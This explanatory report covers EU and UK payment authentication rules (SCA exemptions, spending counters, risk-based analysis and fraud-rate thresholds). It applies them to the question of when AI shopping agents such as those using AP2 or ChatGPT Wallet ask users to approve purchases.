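# Payment authentication thresholds as a model for when AI agents must ask before spending

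## What happens when a payment is approved, and what changes when an AI agent makes it?

A payment authentication threshold is a rule that sets when a bank must check that the person making a payment is its customer. Some rules depend on the amount, others on a running count of recent payments or a score for how risky the payment looks. Banks use them to limit fraud without the delay and annoyance of checking every payment.

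Since 2025, companies have been building payment schemes for AI agents, which search for goods, choose among them and pay on a user's behalf. An agent that asks before every purchase saves its user little work, but one that never asks can spend money in ways the user did not want. The obvious solution is to make the agent ask above a set amount, and banks have long experience with such thresholds. How far that experience helps depends on what a bank checks when it approves a payment, so this section starts with an ordinary card purchase.

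### From the click to the issuer's decision

Suppose a woman buys a pair of shoes online for $95. She is the payer, and the shop is the merchant. The bank that gave her the card is the issuer. The shop's payment provider, the acquirer, accepts and processes card payments for it. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer. This is the usual four-party arrangement, though the Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* notes that on some networks one company both processes the payment and issues the card.

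When a shopper clicks "pay", the shop sends the amount and the card details to the acquirer, which passes the request through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks the account and whether it holds enough money or credit, then approves or declines the payment. Its decision returns by the same route. The Payment Systems Regulator's *What happens when a consumer uses a debit or credit card?* shows, in a diagram of a UK purchase, that the issuer may request additional authentication before it decides. Authentication thresholds govern when the issuer makes this request.

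All this takes seconds, but the money moves later. According to Mastercard's *EU Regulations*, the network adds up the day's approved transactions and works out which bank owes which, and the issuers then pay the acquirers over one to three days. Fraud checks run alongside the approval, before any money leaves the issuer.

### Authentication, consent and authorisation

A shopper's single click settles three separate questions: whether she is the cardholder (authentication), whether she agrees to this purchase (consent), and whether the issuer will accept the payment (authorisation).

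The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), in the text on EUR-Lex, defines authentication as a procedure for verifying a user's identity or the valid use of a payment instrument, such as a card. It also defines a stricter form, strong customer authentication (SCA), which needs at least two independent elements out of something the user knows, something the user possesses and something the user is. A phone plus a fingerprint would do. EU and UK law require SCA for electronic payments in general, with exemptions for defined classes of payment. (The EU has all but finished negotiating PSD2's successor. By the account in Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, member states would have 21 months from the new directive's entry into force to write it into national law.)

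Under the UK rule headed *Consent and withdrawal of consent*, a payer has authorised a payment only if they have consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. They may give this consent before the payment. In the statute, "authorised" describes what the payer did, while in the card industry "authorisation" means the issuer's approval. It is simplest to use "consent" for the payer's agreement and "authorisation" for the issuer's approval.

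Authentication, consent and authorisation don't always occur together, even without an agent. A thief with a stolen card number may get an authorisation although the cardholder neither authenticated nor consented. An honest payer can pass every identity check and consent to the purchase, but still be declined because the account is empty. Under PSD2, a record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove that the payer consented to the payment. The difference between authentication and consent rarely matters at an ordinary checkout, because the same person looks at the basket, enters the card details and touches the fingerprint sensor within a minute or so.

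3-D Secure is a protocol for online payments that lets the merchant and the card's issuer exchange data about a purchase, including details of the device and the payment method, so that the issuer can verify that the buyer is the card's legitimate user. EMVCo, the industry body that maintains the specifications, describes it as a defence against fraud in purchases made without a physical card. Odom's *Optimising online payment authentication with EMV 3-D Secure* describes the protocol's two routes. On the frictionless route, the issuer assesses the risk in real time without asking the buyer anything. On the challenge route, which the issuer uses for payments that look risky or need confirming, the buyer enters a one-time passcode or confirms in a banking app. This kind of challenge is called a step-up, an extra check that the issuer requires only when something about the payment calls for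 it.

A payment token replaces the card number from the point of purchase to the issuer's authorisation, according to EMVCo's *The what, why and how of EMV Payment Tokenisation*. EMVCo's *EMV Payment Tokenisation* (2024) explains that the token's provider can tie it to one device, one merchant or one kind of use, so a stolen token is much less useful to a thief than the card number. Tokens are attractive for agents because the software can pay without holding the card details. But restricting a token to one merchant doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong item there.

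### When the agent submits the payment

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol that Google announced in September 2025, is based on the observation that payment systems are built on the assumption that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of purchase in which an agent acts for the user. When the human is present, the agent shops, but the user sees and approves the final basket and payment. When the human is not present, the user approves only a set of conditions, and the agent completes a purchase that meets them.

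ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, is a human-present system. The user saves a card once. When the agent is ready to pay, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the payment with a face scan, a fingerprint or something similar. The card network then issues a token with its own security code and expiry date. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. So the agent does the searching and form-filling, but the user still confirms who she is and what she wants to buy at the moment of payment.

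After a customer approves a payment, the card issuer or the shop can still refuse the purchase. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that fraud systems may flag legitimate agent purchases, which are then declined or cancelled. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet* adds that approving a payment does not necessarily mean that an order exists, so customers should check for the retailer's confirmation.

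The human-not-present case is harder. AP2's example is the instruction "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". Say the user gives it on Monday morning, when the shoes cost $120. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it takes the instruction to mean. The user confirms with a fingerprint or similar and signs a mandate, a record of what the agent may buy. At three on Wednesday morning, the price falls to $95. The agent fills the basket and signs for this purchase with its own key. The shop checks the basket against the user's conditions, and the issuer decides on the payment as it would on any other. The issuer may require a 3-D Secure challenge, which the user can't answer while asleep.

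So the consent is nearly two days old, and the user consented only to a description. "These shoes" may have fixed the model and the size, but it is unclear whether "below $100" included delivery. If the shoes cost $95 and postage is $9, the shop's price meets the condition but the $104 that reaches the issuer does not. The user may also have had views about an unfamiliar seller or a no-returns sale that never came up on Monday. AP2 has a partial remedy besides the repeating back. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants, for instance because the request names no specific product, can force the user to return and confirm. That helps only if the merchant notices the ambiguity.

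Looser instructions leave more decisions to the agent. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. Within that budget, the agent can choose the airline, accept a nonrefundable fare and add insurance without consulting the shopper again.

This kind of advance consent is already in commercial use. Patrika's *AI Agent in Payment* describes a service from the Indian payments company Pine Labs, live on the gold-savings platform Gullak. In its example, the user tells the agent to buy 5,000 rupees' worth of gold if the price falls below 150,000 rupees per 10 grams, and approves one mandate on UPI, India's instant payment system. The agent watches the price and buys, and the user hears about it afterwards. Gold suits this method because one gram is much like another and the user has named the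 exact sum. The electronics retailer Vijay Sales is using the same system for goods such as phones and televisions, where an agent can make more mistakes.

Authentication also changes when an agent pays. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* raises the question of whether the bank is verifying the consumer's identity or the agent's delegated authority. One option it discusses is storing the result of an earlier check on the human as a token, which the agent uses for later payments. The bank would then have good evidence that the right person appointed the agent, but much weaker evidence that this person approved any particular purchase. Whether this would satisfy the law is a separate question.

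| | Payer at the checkout | Agent, human present | Agent, human not present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication | At payment | At payment | When the user approves the conditions |
| Consent | To a known basket and total | To a known basket and total | To conditions, such as a maximum price |
| Authorisation | Issuer decides at payment | Issuer decides at payment | Issuer decides at payment |

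### A threshold leads to a question, a cap to a refusal

Users and designers can put two kinds of amount into an agent's instructions, and everyday phrases like "spending limit" can mean either. An approval threshold is the amount above which the agent must get the user's explicit approval for a purchase. A spending cap is the amount above which a payment fails, and it can apply to a single purchase or to total spending over a week or month.

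In the earlier shoe example, suppose the approval threshold is $80 and the cap is $100, both applied to the total including delivery. If the total is $72, the agent buys the shoes and reports back. At $95, it has to ask and buys them only if the user agrees. At $104, the payment fails even if the user approves it, unless she first raises the cap.

Products combine caps and thresholds in different ways. When Visa put its payment network inside ChatGPT in June 2026, its product chief Jack Forestell gave the example of a customer who wants wireless headphones under $150; the chatbot finds a pair and buys it. The $150 is a cap, and the example has no threshold. Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026) lists spending limits and required approval steps as separate protections. TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* covers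 a UK trial with Lloyds Bank and the payments company TrueLayer, in which the agent had per-transaction and monthly caps and the customers also confirmed the order. The Legal Context Protocol, the subject of the PYMNTS piece, halts high-value purchases until a person approves them, which is a threshold.

A cap is much easier to enforce than a threshold. An issuer can refuse a $104 payment without knowing what is being bought or what the user wanted, and PSD2 has long let payers and their banks agree spending limits on a card. A cap also limits the damage, but an agent that may spend $100 at a time can still spend $1,000 in ten purchases unless there is a cap for the period too. To enforce a threshold, somebody has to reach the user, show her the real basket, and hold the purchase while she decides, and a sale may end in the meantime. The screen she sees must also be trustworthy. AP2 requires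 the surface where the user gives consent to run on ordinary deterministic code, with no language model handling the communication, because the agent requesting approval might be mistaken or compromised.

### The two errors

With any approval threshold, the agent can interrupt a purchase the user wanted or let through one the user did not want. Raising the threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common.

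A hypothetical week of shopping illustrates the trade-off. The agent proposes batteries for $8, a phone case for $22, dog food for $35, printer ink for $60 and shoes for $95. The user wants everything except the phone case, which fits a different phone, and the shoes, which are the wrong size. We assume, generously, that she reads every question and answers it correctly.

| Approval threshold | Wanted purchases interrupted | Unwanted purchases let through |
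| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 (always ask) | 3 | 0 |
| $30 | 2 | 1 (the phone case) |
| $50 | 1 | 1 (the phone case) |
| $100 | 0 | 2 (the phone case and the shoes) |

No threshold brings both columns to zero, because the wrong phone case costs less than the dog food. ChatGPT Wallet, as launched, is in the top row. The Indian gold purchase belongs in the bottom row, because the agent asks nothing at the moment of payment and only the mandate's terms limit it. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI plans to let users delegate routine purchases later under rules for spending limits, product categories and time periods, which would move the wallet down the table.

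Card issuers know this trade-off well. EMVCo promotes 3-D Secure as a way to stop fraud with fewer false declines and without the friction that makes shoppers abandon purchases. 3-D Secure exists to catch payments made by thieves, and an identity check is a sensible way to do that. But the payer's own agent bought the wrong-size shoes, using her card, on an instruction she confirmed with her finger. Checking her identity again would not reveal the mistake, because she would have to see the size to notice it.

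## How do fixed amounts and counters decide when a bank asks?

When a bank skips an identity check, fixed amounts and counters limit how much an impostor can spend before the bank asks for proof of identity. EU law sets exact amounts in euros, so we can calculate how much money can pass unchecked.

### The requirement and its low-value exemptions

PSD2 requires SCA by default for electronic payments, online account logins, and anything else a customer does remotely that carries a risk of fraud. For online payments, the check must also produce a code that works only for one amount and one payee, so a thief who intercepts it can't change either.

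The exemptions are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), which fills in the technical detail of PSD2. Two of them cover small payments. Article 16 lets a provider skip SCA for a remote payment, which for most people means online shopping, if the payment is no more than €30 and the customer's previous remote payments since the last SCA either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Article 11 applies the same rule to contactless payments in shops, with a limit of €50 for each payment and a counter that allows up to either €150 or five previous payments.

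The single-payment limit caps the loss from one fraudulent purchase, and the counter caps the loss from a series. Without a counter, a thief could spend €30 at a time until somebody cancelled the card. A bank that counted only the number of payments would let through five purchases of any size. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafted these rules, says in a published answer to a firm's question that the contactless counters are meant to prevent indefinite use of a lost or stolen card.

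A successful SCA resets the counter to zero. A thief who has the card but not the PIN can't get past this check. A customer who passes shows that she still has the card, which makes it likely that she made the earlier payments too.

According to the European Banking Authority, the contactless counter resets only after SCA for a payment in a shop or a transaction at a cash machine, not for an online purchase. If online purchases also reset it, a woman who hadn't noticed losing her card could keep shopping online with the saved card number, and each SCA she passed would let a thief make more contactless payments with the lost card.

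Both exemptions are optional, so a bank may demand SCA for a €4 payment if its fraud systems flag it as unusual. The legal amounts set only the latest point at which the bank must ask.

### Seven purchases

Suppose a customer has just passed SCA and then makes seven online purchases, for €28, €22, €30, €15, €25, €10 and €10. None is above €30, so only the counter can trigger a request. Assume her bank skips SCA whenever it legally can. If the bank never asked her to authenticate, the figures would be as follows.

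| Purchase | Amount | Total before it | Total including it | Number of earlier purchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €28 | €0 | €28 | 0 |
| 2 | €22 | €28 | €50 | 1 |
| 3 | €30 | €50 | €80 | 2 |
| 4 | €15 | €80 | €95 | 3 |
| 5 | €25 | €95 | €120 | 4 |
| 6 | €10 | €120 | €130 | 5 |
| 7 | €10 | €130 | €140 | 6 |

When the bank first asks depends on the word "previous". Article 16 limits the total and the number of previous payments. Read literally, this excludes the payment the bank is deciding on. Under the €100 counter, the fifth purchase would then be exempt, because the earlier ones total only €95, and the bank would first ask at the sixth. Under the five-payment counter, the sixth purchase would also be exempt, because exactly five came before it, and the bank would first ask at the seventh.

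The European Banking Authority's answers suggest a stricter reading, in which the bank includes the current payment in its count. When a bank asked whether it could choose between the two counters, the Authority replied that it could. It said customers may therefore go over the €100 total if they have made "less than five transactions" since the last SCA, or make more than five payments if "the sum of all these transactions" stays below the limit. Both phrases make most sense under the stricter reading, although neither directly answers the question about "previous".

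| Counter in use | Leaving out the current payment | Including the current payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 total | Asks at purchase 6, after €120 | Asks at purchase 5, after €95 |
| Five payments | Asks at purchase 7, after €130 | Asks at purchase 6, after €120 |

On the stricter reading, the bank first asks the customer to authenticate at the €25 purchase if it counts the amount spent, and at the first €10 purchase if it counts payments. Either way, once she authenticates, the counter returns to zero and the rest of her seven purchases go through without another request.

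Card issuers don't all describe the rule the same way. François's *What are the limits for contactless payments?*, a help page for the finance app Vivid, gives the example of someone who has made seven contactless purchases of €20. The eighth fails because it would bring the total to €160, so Vivid must be counting the current payment, as the first seven total only €140. Trading 212's *Why are my contactless payments limited* tells customers that they will need a PIN after five payments and may need one after their total *exceeds* €150. The wording about the total sounds more like the literal reading.

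A provider may also choose which counter to use for each payment. The European Banking Authority (EBA) then requires it to track both limits and ask as soon as the customer reaches either. In our series, the bank would ask at the fifth purchase. The EBA prefers that banks pick one counter at the outset, because changing the rule between payments may confuse customers.

The European Banking Authority has said that providers only have to include successfully initiated payments in the Article 16 counters, though they may include failed ones too. It was responding to a firm that worried a fraudster's repeated failed payments would use up the real customer's allowance and cause her to face a check.

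### How much can pass unchecked

A thief can spend the most if he gets the card or its details just after the customer has passed SCA, when the counter is at zero. Under the €100 counter, he can spend up to €100, for instance in three purchases of €30 and one of €10. If the bank leaves the current payment out of the count, he can spend another €30 after reaching €100. Under the five-payment counter, he can make five payments of €30, for a total of €150, or six on the literal reading, for a total of €180.

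| Exemption and counter | Including the current payment | Leaving it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online, €100 total | €100 | €130 |
| Online, five payments | €150 | €180 |
| Contactless, €150 total | €150 | €200 |
| Contactless, five payments | €250 | – |

The last cell is empty because Article 11 uses "previous" for the total but not for the number of payments. The current payment therefore counts towards the limit of five, so the maximum is five times €50.

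A bank that counts payments accepts a larger possible loss than one that counts money, by half online and by two thirds in shops. The two methods also inconvenience different customers. Somebody who buys a €2 coffee every day with a contactless card can buy 75 before a €150 counter triggers a request, but a five-payment counter makes her enter her PIN at every sixth coffee, after spending only €10. Somebody who spends €45 on each grocery trip would prefer the payment counter, because she could make five trips without a PIN instead of three. If small purchases carry little risk, counting money seems the better design, because the bank then asks in proportion to what a thief could have taken.

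These maximums apply to each contactless device. The European Banking Authority has ruled that a plastic card and a tokenised copy of it on a phone or watch have separate counters, even when both draw on the same account. A customer with a plastic card and two simple wristbands could thus spend €450 under the €150 counter. A phone that checks the owner's fingerprint for each payment performs SCA itself, so the exemption matters less there. The firm that raised the question had a good security argument for separate counters. With a shared counter, entering a PIN on the card would also reset the allowance of a lost wristband. The firm also argued that the industry had no common system for tracking all of a customer's devices, and that building one would mean replacing most cards and terminals. The EBA based its answer on the legal definition of a payment instrument. The online counters in Article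 16 are worded differently and refer to payments "initiated by the payer".

### Limits that issuers set themselves

Only an SCA resets the legal counters, however much time passes without spending. In an example on Vivid's help page, a customer makes seven purchases of €20 in January, and the eighth fails in February.

Issuers also use velocity limits, which cap the number or total value of payments in a given period. An issuer might allow a card €500 of online spending a day, or two purchases a day from jewellers, whose goods are easy to resell. It can tell a jeweller from a supermarket because the payment message includes a code for the type of merchant. It might also block a card after five failed attempts in an hour, a common sign that somebody is guessing the security code. This guessing may not show up in the legal counters, which need not include failed payments.

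If our seven online purchases all took place in one evening, a velocity limit of four purchases a day would stop the fifth. If they were spread over seven weeks, they would never trigger that limit, but the legal counters would require SCA at the same purchase in both cases. A legal counter can only end an exemption, so a customer who passes SCA can still make the purchase. An issuer can set a velocity limit to trigger either a step-up or a refusal. If it chooses a refusal, the limit works as a spending cap, and customers can't get past it by proving their identity. Issuers can also keep velocity limits secret and vary them between customers, whereas the €30 legal threshold is public and thieves can look it up.

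Customers can't always tell whether they have hit a threshold, which requires them to authenticate, or a cap, which blocks the payment. One bank described this problem in the question that led the EBA to rule on what resets the contactless counter. The bank limited contactless spending without a PIN over a set number of days. The card's chip tracked payments approved without contacting the bank, and the bank's computers tracked the rest. A customer who went over the limit got a standard decline message that gave no reason and didn't mention that she could insert the card and enter her PIN instead.

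How far a bank may impose such limits without the customer's agreement has also been a legal question. A&O Shearman's *EBA Q&A under PSD2 on settling limits* (2025) reports that the EBA published a Q&A in December 2025 on whether a provider may impose general daily or per-transaction limits on payments through a particular channel, such as mobile banking, to reduce fraud.

Floor limits are an older version of the same idea. Before shops had terminals connected live to the banks, a cashier could accept a card payment below a certain amount on a signature alone, but had to telephone for authorisation above it. The floor limit determined when the shop asked the bank, whereas today's exemptions determine when the bank asks the customer. It saved many phone calls, but a thief who guessed the limit could stay just below it in one shop after another, because no cashier could see the card's purchases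 elsewhere. Tracking those purchases requires a running total that follows the card, like the one the chip provided in the bank's example.

### Where the amounts came from

The EBA held a public consultation on its draft rules from August to October 2016, took advice from a group of banking stakeholders and prepared an assessment of costs and benefits. The legal text gives only brief reasons. A draft of the regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017), justifies the contactless exemption as a way to allow payments that are "user friendly and low risk". It calls for more prudent amounts online because the buyer's physical absence poses "a slightly higher security risk". This explains why the online limit is lower than the contactless one, but not why it is €30 rather than €20 or €40, or why the counter stops at five.

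The regulation has a separate exemption for payments that score as low risk, and it ties the amounts allowed under that exemption to the provider's measured fraud rate. Providers must also record fraud under the low-value exemptions every quarter, which provides evidence for adjusting the €30 limit. But the regulation doesn't raise or lower the limit in response, or require a provider with high recorded fraud to stop using the exemption.

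The contactless limits that shoppers faced rose for another reason, the pandemic. The €50 in Article 11 is a ceiling, and in early 2020 many countries' limits were well below it. Agence Europe's *Covid-19 contactless payment limit has seen an increase in several EU countries* lists 17 European countries, almost all of which had decided to raise limits that started at €20. On 25 March 2020, the EBA urged providers to raise their limits to the full €50. The article counts 29 countries worldwide that had announced increases, so twelve of them were outside Europe and not bound by the EU's ceiling. The pandemic gave shoppers a good reason not to touch keypads, but it hardly changed what a thief could do with a stolen card. The old limits had presumably reflected a judgement about how much inconvenience was worth accepting, and that judgement changed within weeks.

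The UK set higher limits after it left the EU. Credit Connect's *FCA to allow banks to set contactless limits* (2025) records a rise from £45 to £100 for a single payment. Linklaters' *FCA suggests relaxing contactless payment limits* gives the accompanying counters as a total of £300 or five consecutive payments. A thief could therefore take at most £500 from a bank that counted payments, twice the EU figure in nominal terms.

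The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK payment firms, removed the legal requirement for both the £100 limit and the counters on 19 March 2026, according to Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*. Banks and payment providers with strong fraud controls may now set their own. The FCA hopes this freedom will give firms a reason to improve fraud prevention, according to Lewis Silkin's *Banks to have greater flexibility when setting future contactless limits* (2025), and it encourages them to let customers set a personal limit or switch contactless off. Lewis Silkin's *Contactless payments* (2026) adds that the FCA would treat a significant rise in fraud as a possible sign that a firm is using the exemption for payments it doesn't cover. Firms must also consider vulnerable customers when they change a limit.

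Few banks were quick to use the new freedom. *Contactless cards information*, from the banks' trade association UK Finance, tells cardholders that the £100 limit still applies and that they will need a PIN after a certain number of payments or at most £300 of spending. Banks may have held back partly because they must reimburse customers for unauthorised payments, so they would pay for any extra fraud from a higher limit.

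Regulators seem to have set lower limits for online payments than for contactless ones because of evidence about risk, but the exact amounts look like judgements they made after consulting the industry. The best-documented increase followed a public health emergency. Someone designing an approval threshold for an AI agent can copy the combination of a single-payment limit and a counter with some confidence, but has little reason to copy the €30 limit.

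## How do risk-based rules move the amount?

The fixed €30 exemption gives every bank the same limit, however well it stops fraud. Article 18 of the same EU regulation contains a more flexible exemption, transaction risk analysis (TRA). It lets a provider skip SCA for online payments of up to €500 if the payment looks safe and the provider has kept fraud low. Two banks can therefore have different limits, and a bank's limit can rise or fall within a year.

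### What makes a payment low-risk

Article 18 of the European Commission's regulation sets three conditions. The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment must be at or below a reference rate. The amount must be within the limit attached to that rate. Finally, a risk analysis in real time must find none of these warning signs:

- abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer
- unusual information about the payer's device or software
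- malware in the authentication session
- a known fraud scenario
- an abnormal location of the payer
- a high-risk location of the payee

Any one of these signs rules out the exemption, but a payment without them doesn't automatically qualify. The provider must also give each payment a risk score, which must account for the customer's past spending, the payment history of the provider's other customers, and any departure from the customer's usual pattern. If the provider supplied the device or software, the score must also account for the locations of the payer and payee.

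Article 18 doesn't specify which score is low enough, or how odd a purchase must be to count as abnormal. Each provider sets those thresholds itself, but one that sets them too generously raises its fraud rate and can lose the exemption. The lawmakers mostly regulated fraud rates and left the method to providers. The UK adopted the same approach, and the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* has the same conditions and warning signs.

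Unlike the low-value exemption, Article 18 does not limit the number of consecutive payments without SCA. A customer or a thief could make ten €200 purchases in a row if each one passed the analysis. The possible loss has no fixed maximum, and the bank relies on its software to detect that ten purchases in an afternoon are unusual for this customer.

### The fraud rate and the limit it earns

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) lists the reference rates and their limits, and the UK's copy of the regulation has the same figures.

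| Highest payment the provider may exempt | Reference fraud rate, online card payments | Reference fraud rate, online credit transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A rate of 0.13% means 13 cents of fraud in every €100 of payments. To exempt card payments of up to €500, a provider needs a rate of 0.01% or lower. The fraud-rate limits for credit transfers, in which the payer's bank sends money straight to the payee's account, are stricter at every level.

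Multiplying each card limit by its reference rate gives the expected fraud loss allowed on a payment of the maximum size, assuming that payments at the limit are as risky as the average. This loss is 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500, so it is about the same at the lower two levels and much lower at the top one.

Article 19 defines the provider's own rate:

**Fraud rate = value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments of the same type**

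The provider calculates both values on a rolling quarterly basis (90 days). Because the formula uses value, one fraudulent purchase of €2,000 counts as much as a hundred of €20. Fraud counts even if the bank later recovers the money, so a provider can't improve its rate by recovering losses. A purchase that the customer agreed to and then regretted doesn't count, since it is neither unauthorised nor fraudulent.

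Both parts of the fraction cover payments that went through SCA as well as exempt ones, including low-value payments under the €30 exemption. A bank that is careless with small purchases can therefore lose the ability to exempt larger ones, although it can still use the €30 exemption.

Suppose a provider handled €400 million of online card payments in the last 90 days, and €200,000 of that was fraud. Its fraud rate is 0.05%. That is below the 0.06% limit for the €250 level but above the 0.01% limit for the €500 level, so the provider may exempt card payments of up to €250. To reach the €500 level, it would have to cut fraud by 80%, to €40,000.

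The provider must calculate its fraud rate for credit transfers separately. If €120,000 of the €1 billion it handled in transfers was fraudulent, the rate is 0.012%. This is far lower than its card rate, but the limit for transfers is only €100. The provider could let a customer pay €200 by card without SCA but would have to ask her to authenticate a €200 transfer.

Providers disagreed at first about whether to calculate a separate fraud rate for each band of amounts. Someone who asked the EBA about this warned that a single rate would make it much harder for any provider to exempt larger payments. The EBA's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* still requires a single rate for all remote card payments. In its example, a provider with a card fraud rate of 0.10% can exempt payments only up to €100.

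### How a provider loses a limit and gets it back

Under Article 20, a provider whose fraud rate exceeds the reference rate must immediately tell its national regulator and describe how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above the reference rate, it must stop using the exemption in that band of amounts. It may start again after one quarter at or below the rate, once it has notified the regulator and supplied evidence.

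Suppose our provider continues to handle €400 million of card payments a quarter.

| Quarter | Fraud | Fraud rate | Payments between €100 and €250 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €200,000 | 0.05% | The provider may exempt them |
| 2 | €280,000 | 0.07% | It may continue but must report to the regulator |
| 3 | €320,000 | 0.08% | It must stop |
| 4 | €240,000 | 0.06% | It may resume after giving notice and evidence |

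The provider can exempt payments of up to €100 throughout, because its rate never exceeds 0.13%.

The legal text is less clear than the table about the second quarter, but the more natural reading is that a provider can keep using the exemption after one quarter with a rate above 0.06%. Read alone, Article 18 would end the exemption as soon as the rate passed that level, which would leave the two-quarter rule in Article 20 with no purpose.

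The rule is lenient in other ways. A provider whose fraud rate alternated between 0.07% and 0.06% would never exceed 0.06% for two quarters in a row, so it could keep the €250 limit indefinitely, though it would have to report every other quarter. The rule is also slow to take effect. If a bank's risk software started missing fraud on 1 January, Article 20 wouldn't force the bank to stop using the exemption until the end of June. Until then, customers would depend on the bank to tighten its checks, or on the regulator to press it to do so.

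A single rate for all amounts can also produce odd results. Here is the provider's third quarter again, split by payment size.

| Size of payment | Value of payments | Fraud | Fraud rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to €100 | €200 million | €40,000 | 0.02% |
| €100 to €250 | €100 million | €50,000 | 0.05% |
| €250 to €500 | €60 million | €60,000 | 0.10% |
| Above €500 | €40 million | €170,000 | 0.43% |
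| All | €400 million | €320,000 | 0.08% |

Payments between €100 and €250 have a fraud rate of 0.05%, which would meet the 0.06% standard. The provider still has to stop exempting them and make customers authenticate, because more than half its fraud is on purchases above €500, which TRA never covers.

The provider could also regain its limit without reducing fraud. If its card business grew to €540 million and fraud stayed at €320,000, the rate would fall to 0.059%. A single rate is simpler to audit and gives the provider a reason to fight fraud on payments of every size. But it measures how well the provider controls fraud overall, so it may be a poor measure of fraud in the band of payments it unlocks.

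Since providers calculate their own fraud rates, the regulation requires independent checks. Any provider that uses TRA must have its method, its model and its reported fraud rates audited at least once a year. An external auditor must do this in the provider's first year of using the exemption and at least every three years after that. The auditor needs expertise in both IT security and payments. Regulators can also ask for the provider's quarterly fraud records. Article 21 requires these records to list exempt payments separately from those that went through SCA, so they would show whether the exempt payments had more fraud.

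### Step-up at the checkout

At an online checkout, the issuer often applies the exemption through 3-D Secure. The issuer's software gives the payment a risk score while the buyer waits. If the score is low and an exemption applies, the payment takes the "frictionless" route, and the buyer doesn't have to authenticate. Otherwise the issuer issues a challenge, which asks the buyer to authenticate.

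Suppose an issuer has qualified for the €250 limit, scores each payment's risk from 0 to 100, and challenges the buyer when the score is 40 or above. These scores are invented.

| Purchase | Amount | Score | Warning sign | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coat, bought on her usual phone | €180 | 12 | None | No challenge |
| Same coat, at a shop she has never used | €180 | 46 | None | Challenge |
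| Same coat, on an unknown laptop abroad | €180 | 71 | Device and location | Challenge |
| Camera, bought on her usual phone | €320 | 12 | None | Challenge |

The law requires the challenge for the unknown laptop because the issuer found two of the listed signs. At the unfamiliar shop, the issuer's own cut-off triggers the challenge, and a bank with a looser cut-off might have let the payment through. The camera scores as well as the first coat but costs more than €250, though an issuer with a fraud rate of 0.01% could have exempted it.

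A customer can't work out in advance when her bank will ask her to authenticate a payment, because she knows neither her score nor the cut-off, and probably not the bank's fraud rate. This uncertainty annoys honest customers a little, but it also hinders thieves, who can't easily imitate someone else's shopping habits.

If the buyer fails the challenge, the provider must not reveal which element was wrong. It must block further attempts, at least temporarily, after no more than five consecutive failures.

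### Who claims the exemption and who pays for fraud

Article 18 gives the exemption to "payment service providers", which include both the issuer and the acquirer (the merchant's provider). In practice, either can claim it using its own fraud rate. The merchant can't claim it directly but can ask its acquirer to, so a merchant that wants fewer challenges has a reason to choose an acquirer with a low fraud rate.

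The issuer makes the final decision on an exemption. When an acquirer claims one, it can send the payment for authorisation without a challenge. The issuer may accept this or reply that it requires SCA first, which the industry calls a soft decline. The merchant then has to take the buyer through a challenge and submit the payment again.

Under PSD2, a payer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment for which her bank didn't require SCA, unless she acted fraudulently. When the payer isn't liable, the loss falls on the banks or the merchant, and card network rules generally assign it to the side that chose to skip the check. The issuer pays if it let the payment through on its own analysis, while an acquirer that claimed the exemption pays and usually passes the cost to the merchant. If a thief passes the issuer's challenge, the issuer generally bears the loss.

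A merchant that requests an exemption thus accepts some risk of fraud in exchange for fewer abandoned purchases. This may be worthwhile for a shop that sells downloads, because it loses little when a thief takes a copy. It is less attractive to a camera dealer, who loses a camera with each theft. The arrangement gives whoever decides not to ask the customer a financial reason to decide carefully, in addition to the regulator's threat to withdraw the exemption.

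### What the Payment Services Regulation changes

PSD3, the directive that will replace PSD2, comes with a Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which will contain the main rules on SCA and apply directly in every member state. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on both laws on 29 October 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic affairs committee then backed the PSR by 45 votes to two. The full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December 2026. It could still amend or reject the text, but only with an absolute majority of its members.

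The PSR keeps risk-based exemptions without fixing their amounts. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text of 17 April, requires the EBA to draft the detailed rules. Exemptions may still depend on the level of fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs and the payment channel. The text adds a new criterion, whether the payer is a consumer, so the EBA could write different exemptions for businesses.

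For TRA, the EBA must specify when a payment counts as low-risk, which methods and models providers should use, and how they should calculate, report and audit their fraud rates. It must also decide how to allocate fraud between issuers and acquirers. If a thief uses a stolen card at an online shop, the fraud could count towards the issuer's rate, the acquirer's or both, and the EBA's choice may determine which of them keeps a €250 limit.

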